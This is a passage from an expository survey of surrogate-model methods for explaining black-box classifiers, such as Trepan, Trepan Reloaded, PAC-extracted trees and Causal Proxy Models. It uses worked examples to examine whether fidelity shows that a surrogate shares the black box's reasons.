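This is the estimated share of all cases that reach node $n$ and get the wrong answer there. Suppose 60% of applicants reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them, while 20% reach another and the tree agrees on 70%. The scores are 0.03 and 0.06, so Trepan expands the second node first. It stops when each remaining node almost certainly contains only one answer, or when the tree reaches a size limit.

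A split can also combine $n$ conditions and require at least $m$ of them to hold. If a bank approves anyone who meets two of three criteria, one such split can describe its rule, while a tree that tests one criterion at a time needs five splits.

In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, trees with at most 15 splits agreed with the networks on 86% to 96% of test cases, depending on the dataset. They also predicted the real outcomes better than trees learned directly from the data. For heart disease, Trepan's trees were 82% accurate, compared with 71% for those from C4.5, a standard program for learning trees.

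### Which records to invent

Trepan draws each input separately from its distribution in the training data, ignoring how the inputs go together. This produces some impossible people, but it can also help show which input a model uses. For example, the bank lends to holders of its premium card. In the real records, high salaries and cards always go together, so each has an information gain of 1 bit and a program could put either at the top of the tree. When the inputs are drawn independently, the card's information gain is still 1 bit but the salary's is zero, because the invented records include low earners who have cards and get loans.

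In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) generate more realistic records by modelling the training data as a mixture of clusters, within which the inputs vary independently. If one cluster held high earners with cards and another held low earners without them, the generated records would resemble the bank's actual applicants, but the analyst could no longer separate the effect of salary from that of the card. The analyst therefore has to choose between realistic records and separable effects, as when choosing between conditional and marginal Shapley values.

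The algorithm of Bastani and colleagues also generates records more efficiently than an older method, born-again trees, which draws records from the whole population and discards those that don't reach the node under study. If one in a thousand reaches it, collecting 1,000 useful records takes about a million draws. Bastani and colleagues' algorithm calculates how likely each cluster is within the node's limits and draws only records that fall within those limits.

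Their trees had higher fidelity than those of CART, another standard program, in all 12 additional comparisons, though often by a small margin. The trees also changed less from run to run. When the researchers extracted ten trees from a model that predicts diabetes, using 20,000 samples per split, an average of 67% of corresponding nodes matched between any two trees, compared with 25% for born-again trees.

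Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the tree approaches the one the same procedure would build from unlimited queries. This makes the explanation repeatable. But even with unlimited queries, the tree may not match the black box, because the procedure chooses one split at a time and stops at a fixed size.

### Grouping related inputs

Neither tree-building algorithm uses the meaning of the inputs. When several inputs measure nearly the same thing, the tree can be confusing because it may split on one measure of employment in one branch and a different one in the next. *Concept Tree* (Renard, Woloszko and colleagues, 2019) adds expert knowledge by sorting the inputs into named groups. Each split may combine several conditions, but only on inputs from the same group. The program finds the best split for each group and keeps the one with the highest information gain.

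They tested this on a database of 134 monthly indicators of the US economy, whose documentation sorts the indicators into eight groups, such as housing, prices and the labour market. The black box was a random forest that predicted with 82% accuracy whether the unemployment rate would fall. They compared Trepan with two versions of Concept Tree, one that used the documented groups and one that grouped inputs by correlation. The table gives the fidelity of each method, with the standard deviation over five test sets.

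| Conditions per split | Trepan | Expert groups | Correlation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 74% ± 7% | 65% ± 9% | 71% ± 6% |
| Up to three | 72% ± 6% | 76% ± 4% | 75% ± 5% |
| Up to five | 71% ± 4% | 73% ± 2% | 71% ± 8% |

With three or five conditions per split, the differences are too small to favour any method, as Renard and colleagues acknowledge. The expert groups did worst when each split had a single condition, probably because the program can use each group only once on any path through the tree. With one condition per split, a path could then contain only one fact about the labour market, a severe limit when predicting unemployment. Renard and colleagues describe the once-per-path rule as probably too strict.

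Even the best of these trees disagreed with the forest about one month in four. The evidence that grouping indicators makes the trees easier to understand is also thin, because it comes from the judgement of economic experts and not from a test with users. In the ordinary Trepan tree, eight of the nine indicators in the top three nodes already belonged to the labour market group, which Renard and colleagues show by colouring the indicators by group. Colouring a finished tree this way gives readers much of the same information without restricting the surrogate.

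### Rules about direction

Experts often know the direction of an effect but not its size. For example, a higher salary should not count against a loan applicant. *Compensating data shortages in manufacturing with monotonicity knowledge* (2020) describes two ways to include such knowledge when training a model. A hard constraint might require the model's output not to slope downwards at chosen points, while a soft constraint adds a penalty for violations. *DIM* (2025) applies such a penalty to a neural network. It uses inputs selected by experts and takes a fitted linear trend as the reference.

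Both works constrain models that learn from real outcomes. Such data can be scarce or noisy, so a rule about the direction of an effect may correct a pattern that arose by chance in the sample. A surrogate instead learns from the black box's predictions, and if those break the rule, the violation reflects how the black box behaves.

Younger people usually have a lower risk of diabetes, so many doctors might require that predicted risk never fall with age. The diabetes model in the study by Bastani and colleagues did not fit this rule. Among patients under 48 with high cholesterol, the tree extracted from the model predicted a higher risk for the younger ones. Suppose the model's average predicted risk is 0.30 for the younger half of this group and 0.20 for the older half. If the surrogate must follow the rule, its best fit is 0.25 for both halves, which shows no effect of age.

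A soft constraint would hide the violation less completely. With squared errors and a penalty of $\lambda$ times the square of the drop, the surrogate's drop in risk is

$$\frac{0.10}{1+2\lambda}$$

which is about 0.03 when $\lambda$ is 1. Readers would see the right direction but only a third of the effect.

A monotone constraint is more useful when the black box obeys the rule. *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (2012) notes that CART and C4.5 tend to build trees that break such rules even when the data obey them. A surrogate tree could then seem to penalise a higher salary when the black box never does. An analyst can check whether the black box obeys the rule by raising the salary in many records and querying it on the changed records. If the output never falls, the constraint removes an error introduced by the tree-building program. The constraint would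 hide behaviour the reader should know about if the output sometimes falls.

### Equations with physical structure

In physics, domain knowledge can determine the surrogate's structure as well as the direction of its effects. Symbolic regression searches for an equation that fits the data, varying both the equation's form and its constants. The search becomes very large when many variables interact. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, make this search easier by giving a neural network a structure that physicists would recognise.

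The researchers use graph neural networks, which represent each object as a node and compute a "message" for each pair of objects that interact. The network adds up the messages that an object receives and uses the total to predict its motion, much as a physicist adds up forces. Training pushes the network toward using only a few message components. The researchers then apply symbolic regression to each part of the trained network separately instead of to the whole.

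*Interpretable Neural PDE Solvers using Symbolic Frameworks* (2023) explains that the messages should be linear transformations of the forces. They need not equal the forces, because a network that doubles every message and later halves the total makes the same predictions. An equation for the messages therefore gives the form of the force law but not necessarily its scale.

Cranmer and colleagues report that they recovered the known equations, including force laws and Hamiltonians, which describe the energy of a system. The equations also predicted unfamiliar data better than the network did. This is a success for a physicist looking for a law of nature, but a mixed result as an explanation of the network, because an equation that does better on unfamiliar data must disagree with the network there. The method also requires people to influence the network's training and read its internal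 messages, so it can't explain a model that they can only query.

Symbolic regression can also include rules about direction. *Using Shape Constraints for Improving Symbolic Regression Models* (2021) describes ALAMO, a commercial program that restricts an equation's slopes at a sample of input points, so the equation could still slope the wrong way between them.

### Preferring general concepts

Trepan Reloaded uses an ontology to influence which inputs appear in a surrogate tree. Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021), in *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, start from the hypothesis that people find general concepts easier to understand than specific ones. They measure how specific an input $X_i$ is by its information content:

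$$IC(X_i)=1-\frac{\log|\text{subconcepts of }X_i|}{\log|\text{all subconcepts in the ontology}|}$$

The count for each concept includes the concept itself and the empty concept, which nothing satisfies. In a small example with 13 subconcepts, "Entity" covers 12 of them, so its information content is $1-\log 12/\log 13=0.03$ (Confalonieri and colleagues print 0.04). "Loan applicant" covers only itself and the empty concept, so its information content is 0.73.

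Trepan Reloaded then reduces the information gain of the more specific inputs:

$$IG'(X_i,S)=\bigl(1-IC(X_i)\bigr)\,IG(X_i,S)$$

An input as general as "Entity" keeps 97% of its gain, while one as specific as "loan applicant" keeps 27%. The specific input would therefore need to be about 3.6 times as informative about the network's answers to be chosen for the split. The network and its answers are the same in both cases.

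The number of subconcepts depends partly on how much detail the ontology's builders included. In the same example, "Gender" covers four subconcepts, because the ontology lists "Male" and "Female" under it, and keeps 54% of its gain. An input for marital status with nothing listed under it would keep 27%. Adding "Married" and "Unmarried" would raise this to 51%, even though readers would find marital status no easier to understand.

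Confalonieri and colleagues trained one network on a public set of loan applications and another on the heart-disease data. They wrote an ontology for each subject, with 28 classes for loans and 29 for heart disease. From each network they extracted a small, a medium and a large tree with ordinary Trepan, and another three with Trepan Reloaded. The table gives the average fidelity.

| Network | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
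|---|---|---|
| Loans | 92.73% | 92.63% |
| Heart disease | 89.23% | 88.17% |

The ontology therefore reduced fidelity very little. The trees' accuracy on the real outcomes fell more, from 86.0% to 82.8% for heart disease and from 82.4% to 80.9% for loans, but this matters less for a surrogate.

### A test with 63 people

Confalonieri and colleagues then tested the trees on 63 volunteers. Thirty-four saw the loan trees and 29 saw the heart-disease trees, without knowing which trees used an ontology. In the classification task, they used a tree to decide a case, such as whether the bank would lend to a man with two children and an income above €50,000. In the inspection task, they judged whether a statement about the tree was true, for example that a woman's level of education could affect her result. In the "empowerment" task, they used the tree to work out what a refused person could do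 to get a different decision.

| Task and measure | Trepan | Trepan Reloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Classification, correct answers | 87% | 94% |
| Classification, average time | 43 s | 24 s |
| Inspection, correct answers | 78% | 90% |
| Inspection, average time | 28 s | 21 s |
| Empowerment, correct answers | 49% | 67% |
| Empowerment, average time | 117 s | 58 s |

Participants were also more confident with the Trepan Reloaded trees and rated them easier to understand, with an average of 4.50 out of 5 when classifying cases, compared with 4.06 for the ordinary trees. In a fourth task, they saw pairs of trees side by side and generally preferred the one that used the ontology. The Trepan Reloaded trees were slightly simpler in structure, but their advantage in the classification and inspection tasks remained after the researchers allowed for this.

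These are substantial improvements, especially in the task closest to an applicant's concerns. But the participants were students and the researchers' own friends and acquaintances. Of the 63 people, 28 had a PhD and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees, so the results may not apply to a bank's customers. The study also compared only six pairs of trees, and any accidental feature that made one tree easier to read affected everybody who saw it.

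### Missing credit history

Trepan Reloaded assigns an information content of zero to any input missing from the ontology. The formula would normally treat such an input as completely general, but a separate rule sets its gain to zero, so it can never appear in the tree, however much the network relies on it.

In the published example, the loan ontology had no concepts for credit history or education, so the tree built with it uses neither. The tree first splits on gender, which is a more general concept in the ontology than being married or self-employed.

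Some invented numbers show how the ontology can produce such a tree. Suppose credit history has an information gain of 0.40 bits, marital status 0.06 and gender 0.04. Ordinary Trepan would split on credit history first. The weights from the small example reduce the gains to zero for credit history, 0.016 for marital status and 0.022 for gender. The tree then splits on gender first, although gender was the least informative of the three.

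Confalonieri and colleagues suggest that extracted trees like this one could help people find bias in a black box, and give the gender split as an example. An auditor should treat the split only as a reason to investigate, because its place at the top of the tree reflects the ontology as well as the network. A more direct test would be to change only the gender in many applications and count how often the network's decision changes.

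Fixing this omission is easier than noticing it. A program could keep the original gain for missing inputs, or at least list the excluded inputs beside the tree. Otherwise, someone refused because of a poor credit history would not learn from the tree that their credit history mattered.

### Reading the tree or predicting the network

In the main tasks, an answer counted as correct if it matched the tree. For example, a participant who saw a loan tree without education in it could quickly answer that education could not affect the result and be marked right, even though that answer might be wrong about the network. The study therefore shows that people could read the trees more easily, but it doesn't show that they could predict the network better.

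A rough calculation suggests that they might have done both. Averaged over the two subjects, fidelity was 91.0% for the ordinary trees and 90.4% for those that used an ontology. If people's reading errors were unrelated to the trees' own errors, a participant's answer would match the network when both the person and the tree were right, or when both were wrong. With the results from the classification task, this gives

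$$0.87\times0.910+0.13\times0.090\approx0.80$$

for Trepan and

$$0.94\times0.904+0.06\times0.096\approx0.86$$

for Trepan Reloaded. On these assumptions, easier reading more than makes up for the lost fidelity when the aim is to predict the network's decisions. That would still leave open why the network makes them.

Bastani and colleagues tested the step that this calculation assumes. They asked 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning to answer questions using either their extracted tree or a list of if-then rules. One question required working out which conditions mattered for patients taking arthritis medication, and 91% answered correctly with the tree, compared with 65% with the rules. Where they could, the researchers then checked the answers against the black box by averaging its output over many invented patients. For diabetes, the tree's answers matched the black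 box's output on all four questions they could check, and the rule list's answers matched on three.

Four questions are very few, but the procedure would also work for the loan network. The tree without credit history implies that changing only an applicant's credit history would never change the decision. Anyone who can query the network could test this.

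## Does a surrogate that agrees with the black box share its reasons?

The loan trees that Confalonieri and colleagues built with an ontology agreed with the network on about 93% of cases, even though the ontology had no concept for credit history. This high agreement doesn't by itself show that the trees and the network decide for the same reasons. Separating three claims that people can make about a surrogate helps to check whether they do.

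### Three claims about agreement

The weakest claim about a surrogate is that it gives the same outputs as the black box on the inputs tested, which is what fidelity measures. A stronger claim is that the two would agree on every possible input. The strongest is that they reach those outputs by the same computation.

Suppose the earlier bank lends to anyone with its premium card. The surrogate "approve anyone who earns more than $90,000" agrees with the bank on every applicant in its records, so the weakest claim is true. The stronger claim is false because the surrogate and the bank would disagree about a low earner with a card. The two versions of the Old Boys' Club Bank, one checking gender first and the other checking credit first, agree on every possible applicant but refuse Alice for different reasons.

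Researchers often test only the weakest claim, that the surrogate matches the black box's outputs. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (Shrestha, Dubey and Liu, 2025) presents HF-LIME, a version of LIME whose surrogate is made of several linear pieces instead of one. On 50,000 invented records around the case being explained, its error was on average 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier improvement on LIME. This is good evidence that HF-LIME predicts a black box's outputs near a case, but it doesn't show that the linear pieces correspond to anything inside the black box.

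The surrogate's error also depends on the size of the neighbourhood. For one black box trained on wine data, HF-LIME's typical error in the predicted probability was 0.003 in the narrowest neighbourhood and 0.245 at LIME's default width.

### Equally good surrogates with different reasons

When inputs are correlated, surrogates can easily agree with the black box equally well but explain it differently. Suppose a black box rescales an applicant's salary and balance so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then adds them. The two inputs have a correlation of 0.9. An analyst who wants a very simple explanation allows the surrogate only one input.

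The best surrogate based on salary multiplies it by 1.9. Its $R^2$, the share of the variation in the black box's output that it reproduces, is

$$R^2=\frac{1+0.9}{2}=0.95$$

A surrogate based on balance alone does exactly as well. One analyst could tell applicants that salary decides the outcome and another that balance does, and both could report a fidelity of 0.95.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, describe the same problem in models trained on real outcomes. Several models often predict almost equally well while relying on different inputs, which Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. Páez, in *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, extends the point to surrogates, arguing that there is no known ground truth to determine which one is correct.

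A credit officer could break the tie by choosing the surrogate that makes more sense to them, probably the one based on salary. Fidelity would be the same either way, so the officer would have no warning that the choice reflects expectations about lending rather than the black box.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, say that anyone explaining a model should specify the queries the explanation must answer, which kinds of explanation are acceptable, and how to measure error. They call the task identifiable if only one acceptable explanation has the lowest error. If the queries are real applicants and the acceptable explanations are single-input surrogates, the salary and balance surrogates tie for the lowest error, so the task is not identifiable. More varied queries would help distinguish them.

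If the analyst instead invents applicants whose salaries and balances are unrelated, and fits both surrogates again, each reaches an $R^2$ of only 0.5, so the analyst can now see that neither is good enough. A surrogate that uses both inputs has an $R^2$ of 1 and gives them equal weight.

When varied queries are not possible, the analyst can at least report the disagreement. Vidal and Ferry describe programs that list all the nearly optimal models of a given type, and others that find the highest and lowest importance an input can have among those models. These programs work with real outcomes, but an analyst could presumably use the black box's predictions instead. Here, salary would have anywhere from none to all of the importance.

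### A fault that barely lowers fidelity

Average fidelity can also hide a group of people whom the surrogate describes badly. Suppose a hospital's black box gives each pneumonia patient the risk score

$$f=3\cdot\text{old}-1\cdot\text{asthma}$$

where each input is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Half of the patients are old, a tenth have asthma, and the two are independent. The numbers are invented, but a real model of pneumonia risk had learned that asthma lowers the risk. Doctors consider asthma a danger to such patients, so they require a surrogate in which it never lowers the score.

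The best linear surrogate that obeys this rule gives asthma no effect. It is

$$g=3\cdot\text{old}-0.1$$

because asthma lowers the black box's score by 0.1 on average across all patients. Age contributes $9\times0.25=2.25$ to the variance of the black box's score, and asthma contributes $0.1\times0.9=0.09$. The surrogate misses only the part due to asthma, so its fidelity is

$$R^2=\frac{2.25}{2.25+0.09}\approx0.96$$

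| Patients | Share | Black box | Surrogate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, no asthma | 45% | 3 | 2.9 | +0.1 |
| Old, asthma | 5% | 2 | 2.9 | −0.9 |
| Young, no asthma | 45% | 0 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| Young, asthma | 5% | −1 | −0.1 | −0.9 |

The residual is the black box's score minus the surrogate's. It averages zero over all patients, but it is −0.9 for everyone with asthma and +0.1 for everyone else.

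If the hospital admits patients with a score of at least 2.5, the surrogate and the black box agree on 95% of patients. They disagree on every old patient with asthma. The hospital would admit these patients if it used the surrogate and send them home if it used the black box.

The doctors can find the fault by refitting the surrogate without their rule. The new surrogate gives asthma an effect of −1 and has an $R^2$ of 1. Fidelity rises by only 0.04, and someone might dismiss that difference as an acceptable loss for a sensible explanation, so the doctors should also compare the coefficients and the residuals. They can use the rule to choose which residuals to check, because it names the input that the surrogate may be misrepresenting.

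This comparison can fail if another input carries the same information. Suppose the records also show who uses an inhaler, and these are exactly the patients with asthma. A surrogate that obeys the rule about asthma can give inhalers an effect of −1 and reach an $R^2$ of 1, so fitting it again without the rule would not improve its fidelity. A doctor could still notice the fault, but it would appear as inhalers protecting people from dying of pneumonia.

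### Agreement with the model and with the outcomes

A surrogate can reproduce most of a black box's behaviour and still omit the part that made the black box worth using. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, studies this with a linearity score:

$$\lambda(f)=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f(x)-g(x))^2\bigr]}{\mathrm{Var}(f(x))}$$

Here $f$ is a neural network and $g$ is the linear surrogate that best fits $f$'s outputs. The score is the $R^2$ of $g$ against the network's predictions, so a score of 1 means the network behaves exactly like a linear formula.

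Eshbaugh compared each network and its surrogate with an ordinary linear model trained on the real outcomes. One dataset was artificial, with outcomes following $x\sin x$ plus noise, and another contained medical insurance costs. The last three columns show how well each model predicted the real outcomes.

| Dataset | λ | Network's R² | Linear model's R² | Surrogate's R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x sin x | −0.01 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
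| Insurance costs | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

The artificial data show that the score is close to zero when the network has learned a curve that no straight line fits. On the insurance data, the surrogate reproduced 92% of the variation in the network's predictions but predicted costs worse than the ordinary linear model.

Some of this loss is unavoidable, because a linear surrogate can't predict outcomes better than the best linear model on the records used to fit them. It loses whatever the network gained from curves and interactions. The further drop from 0.78 to 0.67 is surprising. If both linear models were least-squares fits to the same records, this drop of 0.11 would be the part of the network's error that a linear formula could correct. The network's total error is only 0.13, so that correction would raise its $R^2$ to 0.98. Training usually removes errors this easy to correct,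 which suggests that some of the drop comes from how the surrogate was fitted or tested.

Eshbaugh also trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80% of the income range. The linearity score was about 0.65 in that range and in the highest-income tenth, but 0.289 in the lowest-income tenth. An analyst who measured fidelity only in the middle of the range would not have seen how badly the surrogate described the network for poorer areas.

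In the highest-income tenth, the surrogate became a better predictor of prices than the network, with little change in its fidelity. Its typical error there was 0.84 and the network's was 0.93, compared with 0.72 and 0.52 in the middle range. Better predictions are useful to someone who wants to know what a house is worth, but they are not evidence that the surrogate explains the network.

### Comparing with a random network

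An explanation of what a network has learned should change if that network is replaced with one that has learned nothing. The title of Méloux and colleagues' paper refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, so it found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs.

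Méloux and colleagues argue that methods for explaining neural networks produce similar false findings. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT language model with random weights. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal values could still tell positive sentences from negative ones with some success. They also cite earlier work in which maps of the important parts of an image still looked plausible after researchers randomised the network's weights.

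Their remedy is to apply the same explanation method to a network with the same architecture and random weights. A finding counts only if it differs clearly from what the method finds in the random network. For classifiers trained on internal values, this removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Méloux and colleagues describe the test as a very low bar, since an explanation can pass it and still be wrong about the trained network.

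A surrogate can accurately describe a random network, which still computes something, so high fidelity to one is not in itself a mistake. It is a warning sign, though, if the surrogates for the trained and random networks show the same reasons. If a program that prefers general concepts puts gender at the top of the tree for a trained loan network and also for most random ones, the position of gender probably comes from the ontology. Likewise, a surrogate that is not allowed to let asthma lower the risk will never show asthma as protective, whatever network it describes.

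People who can only query a black box can't randomise its weights, but they could shuffle its predictions among the records and refit the surrogate. Any pattern that still appears in the refitted surrogate can't come from how the black box responds to its inputs.

### What a guarantee covers

Good fidelity on a small test could be luck. Ozaki, Confalonieri and colleagues (2024), in *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers*, calculate how many queries are needed to make this unlikely. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct". If a tree makes no mistakes on $m$ random queries, the condition is

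$$m\;\geq\;\frac{1}{\epsilon}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{|\mathcal H|\,\epsilon}{\delta}\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with the black box, $\delta$ is the acceptable chance that the guarantee fails, and $|\mathcal H|$ is the number of trees the program could have chosen. A longer version of the formula allows the tree a fixed number of mistakes on the queries, in return for more of them.

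The researchers used this to study gender bias in four language models related to BERT. Each model had to fill in "he" or "she" in sentences about a person's period of birth, place of birth and occupation. The researchers accepted a disagreement rate of 20% and a 10% chance of failure. For trees with three splits, they counted $3^{22}$ possibilities, because the sentences have 22 features. The formula requires $5\times24.9$, or about 124 queries. Allowing larger trees and more mistakes raised this to as many as 546.

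Five periods, nine places and eight occupations give only 360 possible sentences. Six of the 16 sample sizes in the study were larger than that. In those cases, testing every sentence would have needed fewer queries and given the exact fidelity. The formula is more useful when a model has too many possible inputs to test them all.

The guarantee also does not limit the error for any particular group. One sentence in eight is about a nurse, so a tree that disagreed with the language model on all of those sentences, and no others, would have a disagreement rate of 12.5%, well within the permitted 20%. In practice, the rule that a nurse is "she" appeared in the trees more often than any other. But the guarantee did not ensure this, and it applies only to sentences drawn in the same way as the queries.

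Expert knowledge can reduce the number of queries. If experts ruled out half of the features, the number of possible trees would fall to $3^{11}$ and the required queries to 64. But if the black box uses one of the excluded features, there may be no permitted tree that matches it. Ozaki and colleagues assume that some permitted tree reproduces the black box exactly. Without one, the program may never reduce its mistakes to the allowed number, and then the guarantee does not apply.

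Some methods prove agreement on every possible input. Vidal and Ferry's method shrinks a large collection of decision trees without changing any of its predictions. The program starts with a few inputs and looks for a small set of weighted trees that makes the same predictions as the original collection on them. It then searches for an input on which the two collections disagree, adds that input to its list, and tries again. It stops when the search proves that no such input exists.

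This proof requires access to every tree in the original model, so someone who can only send queries can't produce it. The computation can also be very slow, because many problems of this kind are NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case quickly. The result may still be unreadable, too. Reducing 1,000 trees to 50 makes the model faster to run, but few people could follow how it combines 50 trees' predictions.

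Newer versions get smaller models by proving agreement only on inputs that resemble the data, or only where the original model is also confident, which weakens the guarantee. For the bank with the premium card, a rule based on salary could count as equivalent, because the bank's records contain no low earners with cards.

Two models can agree on every input and still compute their outputs differently. The smaller collection of trees has the same outputs as the original but skips trees that the original evaluates. This difference matters to someone asking why a bank refused Alice, but not to an applicant planning what to change, because both models would give the same output for any changed application.

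Looking inside the model may not settle that question either. Méloux and colleagues note that large networks often contain several pathways that can each produce the same behaviour on their own. Researchers have disabled a component that seemed important and seen no change in behaviour, because another part of the network could produce it. Exhaustive studies of very small networks have found several incompatible explanations of the same behaviour.

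### Using an interpretable model instead

Cynthia Rudin argues that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) presents her objection, which others share, as a dilemma. A completely accurate explanation of a complex model would be as hard to follow as the model, and a simpler one must be wrong somewhere. Rudin also objects that explanations of single decisions are incomplete, and that some explanations reveal reasoning nobody could justify.

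The Rashomon effect supports her case. If many models predict equally well, an organisation may be able to choose an interpretable one without losing accuracy. Páez describes a study of 165,000 pretrial release decisions, in which simple rules that used only a defendant's age and any previous failure to appear in court did as well as random forests with 64 inputs. The method was also competitive in 22 other areas. Páez gives these rules as an example of simple surrogates, but their developers trained them on case data rather than a black box's predictions, so they are better evidence that some black boxes are unnecessary.

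That is not true of every task. Vidal and Ferry report that single decision trees are rarely competitive on complex prediction problems, where large collections of trees still do best. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, replacing the network with a linear model would have reduced $R^2$ from 0.87 to 0.78. Vidal and Ferry agree that interpretable models are preferable where possible, but think many situations still require explaining more complex ones.

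Páez defends simple surrogates without requiring them to share the black box's reasons. He accepts that a surrogate may use different features and have a different structure. Physicists may hope to refine a simplification later, but adding all the missing detail back to a surrogate would just recreate the black box. He regards a surrogate as a tool that gives people understanding if it helps them use the black box and correctly answer questions about what would happen if things were different. A surrogate must therefore approximate the black box reasonably well, and researchers must test it on users. He cites a survey in which only 36 of 117 papers evaluating counterfactual explanations had included such a test.

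This standard is reasonable but demanding. For a young patient with asthma, the surrogate for the pneumonia model would show exactly how much being old would raise the score, but it would be wrong about how asthma affects it. A surrogate's usefulness therefore depends on the question, and readers can't tell from an average fidelity of 0.96 which questions it gets wrong.

Oh defends post-hoc explanations for scientific research, where investigators have access to the model and can test what they infer from the explanation. Scientists already learn from simplified models that are false in known ways, and human experts often reconstruct their reasons after deciding. Oh argues that an explanation can be useful in the same way if researchers state its limits and check it against evidence. An explanation can also be useful by revealing flaws in the model's reasoning.

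The defence works best for a biologist who gets a hypothesis from a surrogate and then tests it in an experiment. If the experiment supports the hypothesis, it hardly matters whether the surrogate described the black box correctly. A refused loan applicant can't run a comparable experiment, because they need to know what the lender's model did. An explanation can reveal the model's bad reasoning only if the experts' rules have not already removed that reasoning from the explanation. Someone with a reason to hide a model's behaviour can also deliberately make a surrogate misleading.

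Oh also argues that an interpretable model only approximates the world, so anyone who accepts one should be willing to accept a surrogate that approximates a black box. But a surrogate, unlike an interpretable model, doesn't make the decisions it describes. Suppose the hospital replaced its black box with a linear model trained under the doctors' rule about asthma, and the patients' outcomes followed the same pattern as the black box's scores. Old patients with asthma would score 2.9, and the hospital would admit them. If the hospital kept the black box and used the same rule only in a surrogate, the black box would still send them home.

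## How are causal graphs and surrogates used on language models?

A loan application has a separate entry for each input, so anyone who can query a bank's model can change the salary and leave the balance alone. A restaurant review has no entry for service. Replacing the word "rude" with "friendly" would not remove a complaint about waiting an hour for the bill. People who explain language models therefore often work with concepts, such as the quality of the service, and use a causal graph of how these concepts get into the text:

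$$\text{experience}\rightarrow\{\text{food, service, ambiance, noise}\}\rightarrow\text{review}\rightarrow\text{predicted rating}$$

The concepts are correlated because good restaurants tend to do well on all of them. Suppose a model adds one star for good food and one for good service. If 80% of the reviews that praise the food also praise the service, compared with 20% of those that criticise the food, the average ratings of the two groups differ by 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 stars. This overstates the effect of food by 0.6 stars. To measure it correctly, somebody has to write a second version of each review in which only the opinion of the food is different.

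### Restaurant reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first large set of such pairs from real reviews. Crowdworkers edited 2,299 reviews from the website OpenTable, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes a review with a friendly waiter, and its rating rises from four stars to five. Five workers labelled what each text said about each concept (positive, negative or nothing), and five gave it a star rating. In 99% of the edits, the majority label matched the intended change.

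If $x$ is a review, $\tilde x$ is its edited version and $N$ is the model, the effect of the change on the model is

$$N(\tilde x)-N(x)$$

An explanation method has to predict this difference without seeing the edited review, and its error is the distance between the predicted and actual differences. The table gives the average effect, in stars, of changing each concept from negative to positive. The model is BERT, which the researchers trained to predict ratings.

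| Concept | Effect on people's ratings | Effect on BERT's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two sets of effects well aligned, but the effect of service was about 45% larger for BERT than for people. An explanation that gave service the same weight as people do would look sensible but hide this difference.

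S-Learner, one of the six explanation methods they tested, is a surrogate. It fits a logistic regression that predicts the black box's output from the four concept labels, then compares the regression's predictions before and after changing one label. It predicts the same effect for every review with the same labels, even if one describes a waiter who was a little slow and another describes one who was openly insulting.

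The researchers also tried a very simple baseline. To estimate the effect of better service, it finds another review with the desired labels and compares the model's outputs for the two reviews. Only two of the six methods did as well as the baseline on any of the three measures of error. The comparison was somewhat uneven, because the baseline and S-Learner were given which concept would change and how, while several of the other methods were not.

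### Surrogates trained on edited reviews

Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, trained surrogates on the edits themselves. A Causal Proxy Model starts with the black box's own weights, so building one in this way takes more than queries. It then learns to match the black box on both the original and the edited reviews, by minimising a weighted sum of two terms:

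$$\mathrm{CE}\bigl(N(x),P(x)\bigr)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathrm{CE}\bigl(N(\tilde x),P(x;t)\bigr)$$

Here $P$ is the proxy, $t$ is a marker that names the change, and CE (cross-entropy) penalises differences between two sets of predicted probabilities. Given the review with the rude waiter and the marker for "service becomes positive", the proxy must output what the black box outputs for the version with the friendly waiter. After training, it can predict how such changes would affect the black box's output on new reviews that nobody has edited.

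Another version reserves part of a hidden layer for each concept instead of using a marker. To simulate better service, a program replaces the values in the service part with the values that part had when the proxy read another review that praised the service. Training with these replacements makes the proxy store the relevant information about service in that part.

For BERT, the best earlier methods had an error of 0.74, while both versions of the proxy had an error of 0.45. When the researchers trained the marker version on pairs of separate reviews with suitable labels, its error was 0.63. The human edits used for training came from the same project as those used for testing, so some of the advantage of training on them may come from learning how these workers edit. Asking GPT-3 to write the edited review and then running the black box on it was often nearly as good. For one older type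 of network, this was better than the hidden-layer proxy, with an error of 0.49 against 0.54.

Matching the black box under specific changes is a harder test than matching it on ordinary reviews, but it doesn't show that the two models work in the same way. In a review that complained about loud music, the proxy's noise part responded most to the word "loud" because training had put the information about noise there. The black box may store that information elsewhere or not separate it at all.

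Wu and colleagues also suggest replacing the black box with the proxy, since it predicted ratings about as well. The explanation would then describe the model that makes the decisions. The hidden-layer version predicted its own reactions better than the black box's, and for the older type of network the error fell from 0.54 to 0.42.

### Texts written from a known causal model

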